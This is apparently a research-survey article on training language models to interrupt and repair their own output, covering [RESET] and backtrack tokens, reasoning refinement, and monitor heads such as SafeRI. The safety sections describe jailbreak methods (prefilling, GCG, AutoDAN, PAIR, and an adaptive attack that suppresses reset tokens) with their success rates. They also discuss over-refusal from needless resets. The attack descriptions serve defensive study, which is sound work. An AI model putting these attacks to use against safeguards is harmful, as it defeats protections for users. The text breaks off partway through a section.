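# Training language models to interrupt their own generation when it turns toward failure

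## What it means for a model to interrupt itself

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it often continues after the answer has started to go wrong. Training a model to interrupt itself means training it to stop partway through such an answer and either fix it or abandon it. The failures include false statements, harmful instructions, faulty reasoning and, when the model acts as an agent, a series of actions that makes no progress. Researchers have tested parts of this training separately. *From Confession to Inhibition* (Vermillion, 2026) proposes combining them in a five-stage curriculum, which has no published results so far.

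Suppose a prompt contains a short record about an invented novelist, Ilse Varden, who was born in 1921 and published her first novel, *The Salt Road*, in 1954. The user asks when the first novel came out. The model writes "Ilse Varden published her first novel, The Salt Road, in 1921, when she was", breaks off, and continues, "No, 1921 is the year of her birth. The novel came out in 1954."

The trajectory is everything the model produces on this one attempt, and the prefix is the part it has written at any given moment. The onset is where an outside judge says the failure begins, here the token "1921". The interrupt is an explicit event during generation that marks the trajectory as needing to be reconsidered, repaired or dropped, here the word "No". The repair is the part of the trajectory after the interrupt that corrects the answer. Correction latency is the distance in tokens from onset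 to interrupt, which is five here if each word, number and comma counts as one token.

### Why a model carries on

At each step the model takes the prompt $q$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. To compute those probabilities, the model first computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that encode the text at each position. The last hidden state determines these probabilities, and a separate classifier can also take it as input. Ordinary generation has no step that deletes a token, so once "1921" is in the prefix, the model computes every later token from text that contains it. The rest of a sentence is usually consistent with a date that appears earlier in it.

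The result can be a string of errors the model could have avoided. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

A more recent measurement suggests that the effect grows with model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked successive claims in long factual answers from the Qwen3 family. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Part of this increase arises because the larger models fabricated less overall. The error rate after a supported claim fell from 0.74 to 0.29, while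 the rate after an unsupported one fell more slowly. Neighbouring claims may also be hard for the same reason, so the ratio alone does not prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti got better evidence by adjusting the model's token probabilities, with a stronger model as reference, only between a fabricated claim and the claim after it. This prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications.

How strongly a model tends to carry on after an error depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B-IT had solved correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, cut the text there and made the model continue. The model followed the planted error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When it did reach the right answer, it often continued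 as though the false step weren't there. This silent bypass is not an interrupt, because nothing in the output marks the error. How often the model openly corrected the step is much less certain, because the share of continuations classed as silent bypass, among those that avoided a wrong answer, ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the instructions given to the judging model.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, counted only explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". They began Llama-3.3-70B's answer with 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic text. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of trials, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The off-topic openings came from responses that had already recovered once under artificial interference, so the rate may not carry over to other errors. Still, when the failure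 is as plain as being off topic, stopping seems harder for the model than recovering afterwards.

### Other ways of stopping and correcting

An interrupt happens during the answer, and the model's own processing triggers it. In the Varden example, a refusal at the start would have to rest on the prompt alone, which does not determine whether the answer will fail. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that read both images and text, which may safely refuse a harmful-looking request on one attempt and answer the same request in detail on another.

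With a correction at the end, the model leaves the false date in place, finishes the answer and adds a retraction before its turn ends. A confession comes later still, as a separate report on the completed answer. In both cases the model can use the full text as evidence, but by then a reader may have relied on the error, or an agent may have acted on it. Later review is also not dependable in general. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which models asked to review their answers in a follow-up turn could not reliably correct them without outside feedback. This seems at odds with the high recognition rates that Zhang and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that recognising a single false claim is a narrower task than finding and fixing a fault somewhere in a long solution.

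An external stop is also different, because a user or a program decides when it happens. Reasoning models handle some of these stops badly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan et al., 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 60% when new information arrived late in the reasoning.

A model can interrupt itself by writing text, either an ordinary phrase such as "wait" or a special correction token that signals a restart. The interrupt can also be a signal from a monitor head, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states during generation. An agent can also interrupt itself with a tool call, which instructs outside software, for example to restore an earlier state of the work.

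### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a finished example and adjusts the weights so that the example's tokens become more probable. Applied without care to the Varden answer, it would also make "1921" more probable, and the model would learn to state a false date and then correct it. A loss mask prevents this by excluding chosen tokens from the training objective. With $S$ as the set of token positions that remain, the quantity to minimise is

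$$L = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

In the example, $S$ begins at "No". The model still conditions on the false opening, since $y_{<t}$ contains it, but is not trained to produce it.

Ma and colleagues join three pieces of text: an opening, a transition such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. They mask the prompt and the opening, and they cut the opening just before the first clearly risky token, so the example doesn't contain the harmful passage. McKenzie and colleagues instead keep an off-topic passage in each example and mask it, which is closer to the Varden case.

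They fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures in which 10–90% of the examples contained a correction, then tested it under steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden states to push the text towards an irrelevant topic. More correction examples produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The training may have taught the model to say it was correcting itself without teaching it how to do so, or the continued steering may have limited how good any correction could be. The experiment used one recipe on one model and cannot separate these explanations.

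### Learning from compared attempts

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts in place of prepared examples. The model answers the same prompt several times, a checker gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, let $\mu$ be the mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that mean:

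$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1 - \mu)^2 + \cdots + (r_G - \mu)^2}{G}}$$

The advantage of attempt $i$ is the distance of its reward from the mean, counted in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Each of four attempts at the Varden question gets reward 1 if the answer settles on 1954 and 0 otherwise. Two of them settle on 1954, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

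| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States 1954 directly | 1 | +1 |
| States 1921, interrupts, repairs to 1954 | 1 | +1 |
| States 1921 and ends there | 0 | −1 |
| States 1921 and adds invented details | 0 | −1 |

If the repaired attempt had been the only correct one, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The repaired attempt's advantage would then be about +1.73, and each of the others' about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by $\sigma$, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

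GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt. In the second row of the table, the false "1921" receives +1 along with the interrupt and the repair, so training encourages both the mistake and its correction. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, call this the credit assignment problem, because one score for the whole attempt assigns every position equal responsibility for the outcome.

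A model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Every $r_i - \mu$ is zero and so is $\sigma$, and implementations either skip the group or set its advantages to zero. This matters for rare behaviours such as interruption. If a model interrupts itself in one attempt out of ten, a group of four contains no interrupts about 66% of the time, and comparing those attempts gives no information about interrupting. Larger groups help (the figure is about 19% with sixteen attempts), and so does prior fine-tuning on examples, which makes interrupts common enough to compare.

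Interrupts can arise without any examples to learn from. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling sixteen attempts per question and rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reasoning, and in one algebra problem it broke off with "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. The frequency of "wait" does not measure how many of those pauses followed a real error.

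### Two meanings of "early"

In most accounts, an interruption should come early, which can mean near the start of the response or soon after the onset of the error. Suppose one solution goes wrong at token 900 and the model interrupts at token 910, while another goes wrong at token 50 and the model interrupts at token 300. The second interrupt is nearer the start of the response, but it comes after 250 tokens of faulty work, compared with ten for the first. A reward based on position in the response would favour the second interrupt, despite its longer latency. It would favour an interrupt in the first few tokens even more, when there may be no error yet, and so would encourage false alarms, which are interrupts on trajectories that had not gone wrong.

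Experiments often record where in a response trouble arises, because position is easy to control. Jia and Mu planted errors at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, and Wu and colleagues cut it at set fractions. Position doesn't measure how fast a model reacts to the trouble.

Chakrabarti's measurements give some reason to want a fast reaction. The model's uncertainty about its next token rose at the onset of a fabrication and fell by half in less than one token, while the gap between the model and a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. A detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty therefore has very little time to react. But the text itself can also be a cue. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the Llama model sometimes restarted after hundreds of characters of off-topic text, when it had no other cue.

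A weakness of latency as a measure is that someone must decide where the failure begins. Ma and colleagues note that unsafe content may emerge gradually or depend on context, so no single token marks its start. If the training data put the boundary too early, the model intervenes needlessly and becomes less useful. If they put it too late, harmful text appears before the model interrupts. Two judges will probably mark the same token when the error is a false date, but they may disagree about a proof that rests on a bad plan. One might mark the plan and the other the first wrong equation, perhaps hundreds of tokens later, so the same interrupt would count as slow by the first judgment and nearly immediate by the second.

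## Interrupts written as reasoning passages or correction tokens

The simplest interrupt is one the model writes into its own output. In the Varden example it was the word "No", and the user could see the false date, the interrupt and the repair in the answer. A model can instead write a correction token, and software between the model and the user then removes some of the text. The model can also interrupt itself in the reasoning it writes before the answer, so the answer contains only the corrected version.

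Software can hide the faulty text from the user but can't remove it from the prefix, where the interrupt follows it. Training can make a good continuation likely after a fault and an interrupt, even when the fault alone would lead to more faulty text.

### The [RESET] token

Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon had earlier given a language model a backspace token, which it can use any number of times to remove the preceding token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead used a [RESET] token that discards the whole answer so far. They assumed that the model uses it at most once, which let them train the behaviour with standard methods. They expected that a model would find it easier to recognise an unsafe answer after writing some of it than to avoid every unsafe opening.

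Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter. The model begins "Here is a letter that will frighten", writes [RESET], and continues "I can't help with threats." When the answer is complete, the software deletes the unsafe opening and the token, so the user receives only the refusal. Until then, the opening stays in the model's context, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues think it may help the model write a safer second answer.

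Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, and each example needs a prompt $x$, a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$. The researchers cut the unsafe response at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled the remaining opening unsafe. A very early cut would leave the model no sign of danger to learn from, and a late one would waste tokens. With $u$ as the unsafe opening, the loss for one example is

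$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{RESET}, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to reset after the unsafe opening and then answer safely. The second trains it to give the safe answer directly. A loss mask excludes the opening $u$.

This stage had little effect on its own. Afterwards Gemma-2-2B reset in 2.4% of its answers to harmful prompts, and Llama-3-8B in 0.2%.

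The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. With $y_w$ as the preferred response, $y_l$ as the rejected one and $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the model before this stage, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

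Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss depends on the difference in brackets. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues built one set of preference pairs to encourage resets and another to discourage needless ones. In the first set, the preferred response is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response is the complete unsafe answer. In the second, the preferred response is a complete safe answer, and the rejected response is the opening of that answer followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

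Both responses in a pair start with the same words. The probability of those words appears in both fractions and cancels, so training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the unsafe opening. The comparison begins at the token where one response resets and the other continues.

After this stage Gemma reset in 60.6% of its answers to harmful prompts and Llama in 49.9%. Many of these resets must have been false alarms. A Llama model trained on the same data without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of the prompts, although the resetting model may have begun unsafely more often than that. In one published example the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. The pairs meant to discourage resets may be partly responsible. The text after each needless reset is unsafe, so the model can satisfy the comparison by making only that text less likely,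 and not the reset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention pairs in which a reset leads from one safe answer to another, but they did not try them.

### Safety, attacks and speed

The experiments started from versions of Gemma and Llama with no earlier safety training, and used 12,260 general preference pairs and 1,367 safety pairs. Adding resets to the two training stages lowered the share of unsafe answers on 1,033 harmful prompts from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma and from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly for Gemma (5.20 to 4.96) and rose for Llama (6.68 to 7.12). Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and graded the answers, so the results may leave out any kind of harm it fails to recognise.

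The gain was larger when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. With random sampling, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of prompts, and the resetting model to 2.8%. When each model answered every prompt ten times, the ordinary model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of prompts, and the resetting model to 16%.

They also tested four attacks. A prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer, for example "Sure, I'm happy to help with that". GCG searches for a string that makes a harmful answer likely when added to the prompt. AutoDAN rewrites handwritten jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training. The fourth attack adapts GCG to prevent resets. In every case the attacker has the model's weights but cannot put [RESET] in the prompt or directly change its probability.

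With $t$ as the harmful text that the attacker wants and $a$ as the added string, the adaptive attack minimises

$$L(a) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x, a) + \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 5 + \log p_\theta(\text{RESET} \mid x, a, t_{<i})\bigr)$$

The first term makes the harmful text likely. The second penalizes each position where the probability of a reset exceeds $e^{-5}$, about 0.7%. If the model writes the harmful text but resets later, the attack adds the new text to its target and searches again, for up to an hour per prompt on one H100 chip.

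| Attack | Gemma without resets | Gemma with resets | Llama without resets | Llama with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The percentages are the attacks' success rates. The adaptive attack is hard to carry out because it has to keep the reset unlikely at every token of the harmful answer. AutoDAN isn't designed to prevent resets, but it succeeded more often against both resetting models. Its long prompts are unlike anything in the training data, and Gemma reset in only 23.5% of its answers under this attack. A model that doesn't detect harmful output won't interrupt itself, so an attacker may not need to target the reset token.

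Resets also slow responses. On the harmful prompts, users of the Llama model waited about a second longer for the first word they would keep, and the number of useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. The model rarely reset on ordinary requests, so the effect there was much smaller.

An operator can adjust this trade-off with a logit bias, a number added to a token's score before the model turns its scores into probabilities. A bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset at any position by $e^5$, or about 148. In the Llama tests, this restored most of the lost speed and left safety similar, so the needless resets were probably the ones to which the model gave lower probability. A bias of −20 roughly doubled the share of unsafe responses to about 3%, still below the 5.2% for the model trained without resets. Either some resets were probable enough to occur even with that bias, or part of the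 safety gain came from the preference training itself.

### Replacing only the faulty passage

A reset works well when the model should refuse a request, because little of the discarded text was worth keeping. It works much less well when a long, useful answer contains one offensive sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for such answers. The model writes a backtrack token, copies the faulty passage word for word, writes a replace token, gives a safe version and continues. The copy marks exactly which words to replace. In one example, a description of a good leader includes the sentence "He is smart and confident", and the replacement begins with "They". The model's context then contains the faulty passage twice and the replacement once, though the finished answer needs only the replacement.

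In this example, tokens 961 to 980 of a 1,000-token answer are faulty. The model interrupts immediately after them, writes a 20-token replacement, and completes the answer with another 20 tokens. The table includes a format that deletes a stated number of tokens. It also includes an ordinary phrase such as "No, that is wrong", counted as five tokens.

| Form of interrupt | Tokens in the interrupt | Tokens copied or rewritten | Total generated |
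|---|---|---|---|
| [RESET] | 1 | 980 | 1,981 |
| BSAFE | 2 | 40 | 1,042 |
| Deleting a stated number of tokens | 2 | 20 | 1,022 |
| Ordinary phrase | 5 | 20 | 1,025 |

The reset nearly doubles the number of tokens generated, and the model may make new mistakes while rewriting the 960 tokens that were fine. For a fault of $f$ tokens that ends at position $p$, with a replacement of the same length, a reset adds $p + 1$ tokens and BSAFE adds $2f + 2$. A reset adds fewer tokens only when $p$ is at most $2f$, so a 20-token fault would have to end within the first 40 tokens. Many unsafe answers go wrong that early, and the model has little to rewrite if the new answer is a short refusal.

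To create training data, Sel, Li and colleagues had Gemma2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers that contained harmful sentences and corrected versions of them. BSAFE trains the model to produce harmful text, but only as a copy after a backtrack token.

When asked to continue 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic, Gemma2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison probably favours BSAFE, because the test answers had the same structure as its training examples. The reset method also came from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who train on harmful openings followed by refusals, so the comparison did not test the preference-trained [RESET] token.

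Scores on two mathematics benchmarks barely changed, but the quality of answers to everyday chat requests fell. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data with an ordinary model on such requests. A stronger model judged the answers and preferred the ordinary model's 71.8% of the time. When the researchers instead made the training data by inserting faults into good existing answers, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons, so BSAFE's kind of data had caused most of the loss.

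In the same paper, the version that deletes a stated number of tokens used 68 to 73 fewer tokens than the copying version, on average, in each response that contained a correction. With identical training data, 17–22% of harmful requests succeeded against the copying version and 14–17% against the deletion version.

A correction can be as small as deleting one token. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) trained models of 100 and 300 million parameters to write by inserting tokens, moving a cursor and deleting single tokens. For 5% of the tokens in the training text, the example inserts a wrong token taken from nearby, deletes it and inserts the right one. A loss mask keeps the models from being trained to produce the wrong token. The trained models deleted a token they had just repeated by mistake with probability 0.85–0.87 and a correct token with probability 0.01–0.04, but they rarely caught a wrong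 token that looked plausible. Wrong tokens drawn from the surrounding text may be too easy to spot to teach models to catch believable mistakes, such as a false date.

### Refining the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, so an interrupt during the reasoning can fix a mistake before the answer begins. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, ProActive Self-Refinement (PASR), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. A system prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. At any point in the reasoning, the model can open a refine tag, write what to reconsider or improve, close the tag and continue from the revised version. It can do this several times or not at all.

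The researchers trained this behaviour with GRPO, using about 40,000 general questions and eight attempts per question. The reward for each attempt is the sum of three parts. The first is 1 if the tags are in order and −1 if not. The second is the answer's accuracy, which a judging model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores from 0 to 1. The third compares that accuracy with the average for several answers written without refinement. It is 1 if the attempt is clearly better, −1 if clearly worse and −0.5 if about the same, so a refinement that doesn't improve accuracy is penalised. For example, if the unrefined answers average 0.6, a well-formed attempt that scores 0.9 earns 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, and one that scores 0.6 earns 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1.

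On ten benchmarks, PASR raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 60.9 to 69.1 and cut its average response length by 41.6%, from 1,303 tokens to 761. The model's score rose from 71.2 to 85.3 on DROP, a reading test, and from 36.3 to 53.0 on summarisation, but only from 80.2 to 81.4 on the MATH benchmark. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 25.0 to 24.5. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose from 55.9 to 61.7 but responses became 8.4% longer, so the method does not always shorten output.

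Reinforcement learning was necessary in these experiments. Prompting Qwen3-8B to refine its work lowered its average to 51.4, and supervised fine-tuning on good examples of refinement gave 52.6. However, Han and colleagues did not compare PASR with a model given the same reinforcement learning for accuracy without the refine tags, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the refinements.

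Their closer look at the refinements does not settle this. Of 384 sampled questions, the original model answered 267 incorrectly, and PASR answered 235 of those correctly. PASR also gave wrong answers to roughly one in six of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, or about 5% of the sample. Accuracy rose from about 30% to 87%, far more than on the benchmarks, so these questions can't be representative of them.

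Han and colleagues classified 2,678 refinements from training, and about 92% brought the text closer to the request or added missing information rather than correcting it. These edits are useful, but many are not interrupts. Corrections were much more common in mathematical problems.

### Preference pairs for safe reasoning

In *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues train models to keep harmful material out of their reasoning, whereas PASR is meant to improve answers. They look for the step where the model begins to go along with a harmful request and replace it with a "safety trigger", a step that recognises the danger. The model continues reasoning from there. They then pair the new reasoning, as the preferred response, with the original as the rejected one.

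If a user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, the model's reasoning might start with "The user wants an email that looks like a bank notice" and continue with "I should make it sound urgent." The intervention replaces the second sentence with "Wait, this would help someone steal from people." Both versions share the opening sentence, so preference training acts on the choice between the two continuations. In the [RESET] pairs, by contrast, the preferred response still contains unsafe text. A corrective pair teaches the model to turn away at the critical step, but gives it less practice at recovering after it has gone past that step.

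Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that any fixed set of corrections covers too few of the mistakes a model will make, and that those mistakes change as training proceeds. They instead collect the model's failures during reinforcement learning. A guard model checks the reasoning token by token, and the system stores everything up to the first unsafe token. The model later continues from that point and earns a reward if its final answer is safe.

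On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, Qwen3-8B answered safely 56.0% of the time before training and 95.1% afterwards. Reinforcement learning without the stored failures gave 82.8%. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that has the model recover from flawed reasoning inserted in advance. RECAP gave 80.2%. These results support practice on a model's own failures over practice on fixed ones. The experiments did not include corrective preference pairs, so they do not show that the approach beats that method.

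Recovery was also much weaker when the harm was hard to see. In one test, where the harmful intent entered the reasoning gradually, two smaller models trained with Self-ReSET gave safe answers in only 23.5% and 37% of cases. The best competing method reached 3% and 10.5%.

### Choosing a written form

The choice of form matters most when users read the answer as the model writes it. The model can emit [RESET] at any point, so the operator must either hold back the whole answer or show text that may later be deleted. Removing a harmful instruction does little good once the user has read it. Formats that delete only a passage need a shorter delay. Sel, Keshava and colleagues describe a small buffer that holds the newest tokens until they are unlikely to change. It must be long enough to hold the fault and any text between it and the interrupt, which is 20 tokens in the worked example and takes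 roughly a second at the speeds they report. If the interrupt comes 200 tokens after the fault, that buffer is too short. BSAFE adds a pause while the model copies the faulty passage.

Interrupts in the reasoning avoid this problem, because the answer starts only after the reasoning has ended. However, PASR allows refine tags only inside the reasoning, so the model can't use them to correct a fault that first appears in the answer. If users can read the reasoning, they can read any harmful text in it. Self-ReSET rewards a safe final answer but does not remove the unsafe passage before it.

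Correction tokens are the easiest form of interrupt to adjust, since one logit bias makes them more or less frequent. BSAFE can use a separate token for each safety policy, so an operator serving medical researchers could turn off corrections of medical information and keep those for racist language, provided the model chooses the right category. Ordinary phrases are harder to control, because a bias against words such as "wait" and "no" would also distort normal sentences that use them. A bias against the opening refine tag should work in principle, but Han and colleagues report no test of it.

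Ordinary phrases are the easiest to read and need no special software. The user sees both the mistake and the correction, which helps when they might have believed the mistake, such as a false date. Correction tokens leave a cleaner answer but hide the change unless the operator keeps a record. They also depend on software to remove the text. Anyone who runs the model without that software will see the unsafe passage followed by a stray token.

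## Interrupts triggered by a monitor head

Models often continue without writing an interrupt when they should. A monitor head can trigger one without relying on the model to write it. The head is a small classifier that computes a score from the model's hidden states at each token. When the score crosses a threshold, it triggers an interrupt, which can be a temporary adjustment to the model's weights or the end of the attempt.

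### How SafeRI redirects an answer

Ma and colleagues designed SafeRI for models that read images and text and have already had safety training. Such a model refuses most harmful requests, so correcting every answer would mostly disturb answers that were fine. SafeRI leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds the monitor head and an adapter. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that steers an answer away from harm, and a gate switches it on and off.

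The head is linear. Let $h_t$ be the last hidden state before the model draws token $t$. The head multiplies it by a matrix $W_h$, adds a constant $b$, and gets one number for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The softmax function turns these into probabilities, and the risk score is the second of them:

$$r_t = \text{softmax}(h_t W_h + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

For Qwen3.5-9B, whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, the head has only 8,194 weights.

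The gate opens when $r_t$ exceeds 0.8, but it takes effect one token late. The computation that produces $h_t$ also produces the probabilities for token $t$, so those probabilities are already fixed when the score is available, and the adapter can first influence token $t+1$. Running the model again with the adapter on would remove the delay but double the computation for that token.

A counter decides how long the gate stays open. With a window of $K$ tokens and a threshold $\tau$,

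$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} K & \text{if } r_t > \tau \\ \max(c_t - 1,\ 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the adapter is on for token $t$ whenever $c_t$ is above zero. SafeRI uses $K = 8$. Suppose the score exceeds 0.8 at token 40 and nowhere else. The adapter then helps to produce tokens 41 to 48. If the score exceeds 0.8 again at token 45, the counter goes back to eight and the adapter stays on until token 53.

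While the gate is open, the adapter changes weight matrices in five of the model's middle layers. Each such matrix $W$ becomes $W + 2BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices learned in training. This is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large model by training a small number of added weights, here about 6.1 million for a model of 9 billion. When the gate is closed, the added term is zero and the original model alone determines the next token.

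Eight tokens can be enough to start a refusal, though not to complete one. In a published example, the user asks how to manufacture nuclear weapons and the model begins by describing a picture of an explosion. The gate opens and the answer continues, "But it could be unsafe and illegal so I should refuse". When the window ends, the original model continues from a prefix that already contains the start of a refusal. The same tendency to stay consistent with earlier text that makes a false date persist makes the model more likely to continue with the safe answer. If the text drifts towards harm again, the gate reopens when a new score exceeds the threshold.

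### Training the head and the adapter

All the training examples come from SPA-VL, a public collection of questions about images with preferred and rejected answers. Language-model agents select the unsafe answers and mark where each one becomes unsafe, while other methods use external guard models for this. A stronger model then writes the transition and the safe continuation to complete each example.

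The first training stage changes only the head. In each unsafe answer, the state just before the first clearly risky token gets the label "imminent risk". A sample of states from the prompt and the early part of the answer get the label "ordinary", and all other positions are left out of the loss. With $M$ as the set of labelled positions and $a_t$ as the label at position $t$, the head minimises

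$$L_{\text{head}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \log p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The positive labels therefore cover the text leading up to the harm but none of the harmful text. If the head misses the boundary, it can detect the harm later only by generalising from these examples.

The second stage freezes the head, which has already learned when to intervene, and trains the adapter to write the transition and the safe continuation, with the loss mask described earlier. Neither part learns from answers that the combined system produces, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. In use, the adapter may meet situations that the fixed examples don't contain, such as a prefix it has already half corrected.

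The position of the boundary label matters because of the one-token delay. Suppose an unsafe answer contains "mix the" followed by the name of a chemical, which is the first risky token. The label belongs to the state after "the", but a high score there opens the gate only for the token after the name, so the name still appears. Moving the label back to the state after "mix" would fix this, but that state contains less evidence of harm and looks more like the states in harmless recipes, so the head would open the gate unnecessarily more often. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary has to allow for the delay. They tested different thresholds, windows and adapter layers, but report no comparison of boundary positions.

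### What SafeRI gained

The main comparison used five safety benchmarks and three general tests of image understanding. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-9B, and higher is better in both columns.

| Version | Safety average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 88.85 | 44.95 |

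SafeRI got most of the permanent adapter's safety gain with almost no loss of general ability. The gate helped most clearly on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original model and SafeRI both scored 90.50, while the permanent adapter scored 81.33 because it refused too many harmless questions.

The safety gain is small partly because the original model already responded safely to 99.62% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. On HADES, which hides harmful intent in images, SafeRI cut the share of unsafe answers from 5.1% to 1.7%. The three other models gained between 0.71 and 1.16 points in average safety, and one of them lost 1.47 points in general ability.

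Some details make the result look less secure. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 by comparing scores on benchmarks that also appear in the main evaluation, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high. Lengthening the window from 8 to 12 tokens lowered the safety average to 86.54, no better than the original model, although leaving the adapter on all the time gave 89.41. Nothing in the design explains why the longer window should be worse than both the shorter one and an adapter that is always on. SafeRI also gave almost no protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. After ten attempts, the attack succeeded 25.31% of the time against the original model and 24.06% against SafeRI.

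A monitor head is much more useful if it responds to the answer rather than just recognising dangerous prompts, since the same prompt can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. Ma and colleagues tested this with pairs of answer openings to the same question, one refusing or redirecting and the other willing to comply. The head's score crossed the threshold in 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings that crossed it were unsafe. Since there were equal numbers of each kind, about 12% of the safe openings also crossed it. The head therefore does respond to the answer, but false alarms are not rare on sensitive subjects.

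The monitoring also takes time. On 20 harmful requests, the average response took 8.9 seconds with SafeRI and 7.5 without it, even though SafeRI's answers were shorter.

### Stopping when success is unlikely

Redirecting the text suits a harmful answer because the model can nearly always switch to a refusal. A failing proof may be harder to redirect, and it may be better to abandon it and pass the problem to a person or a stronger model. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds a stop action that the model can choose at each token. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward $r_\perp$, which represents how useful the fallback is.

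The value of a prefix is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there:

$$V_t = P(\text{correct} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

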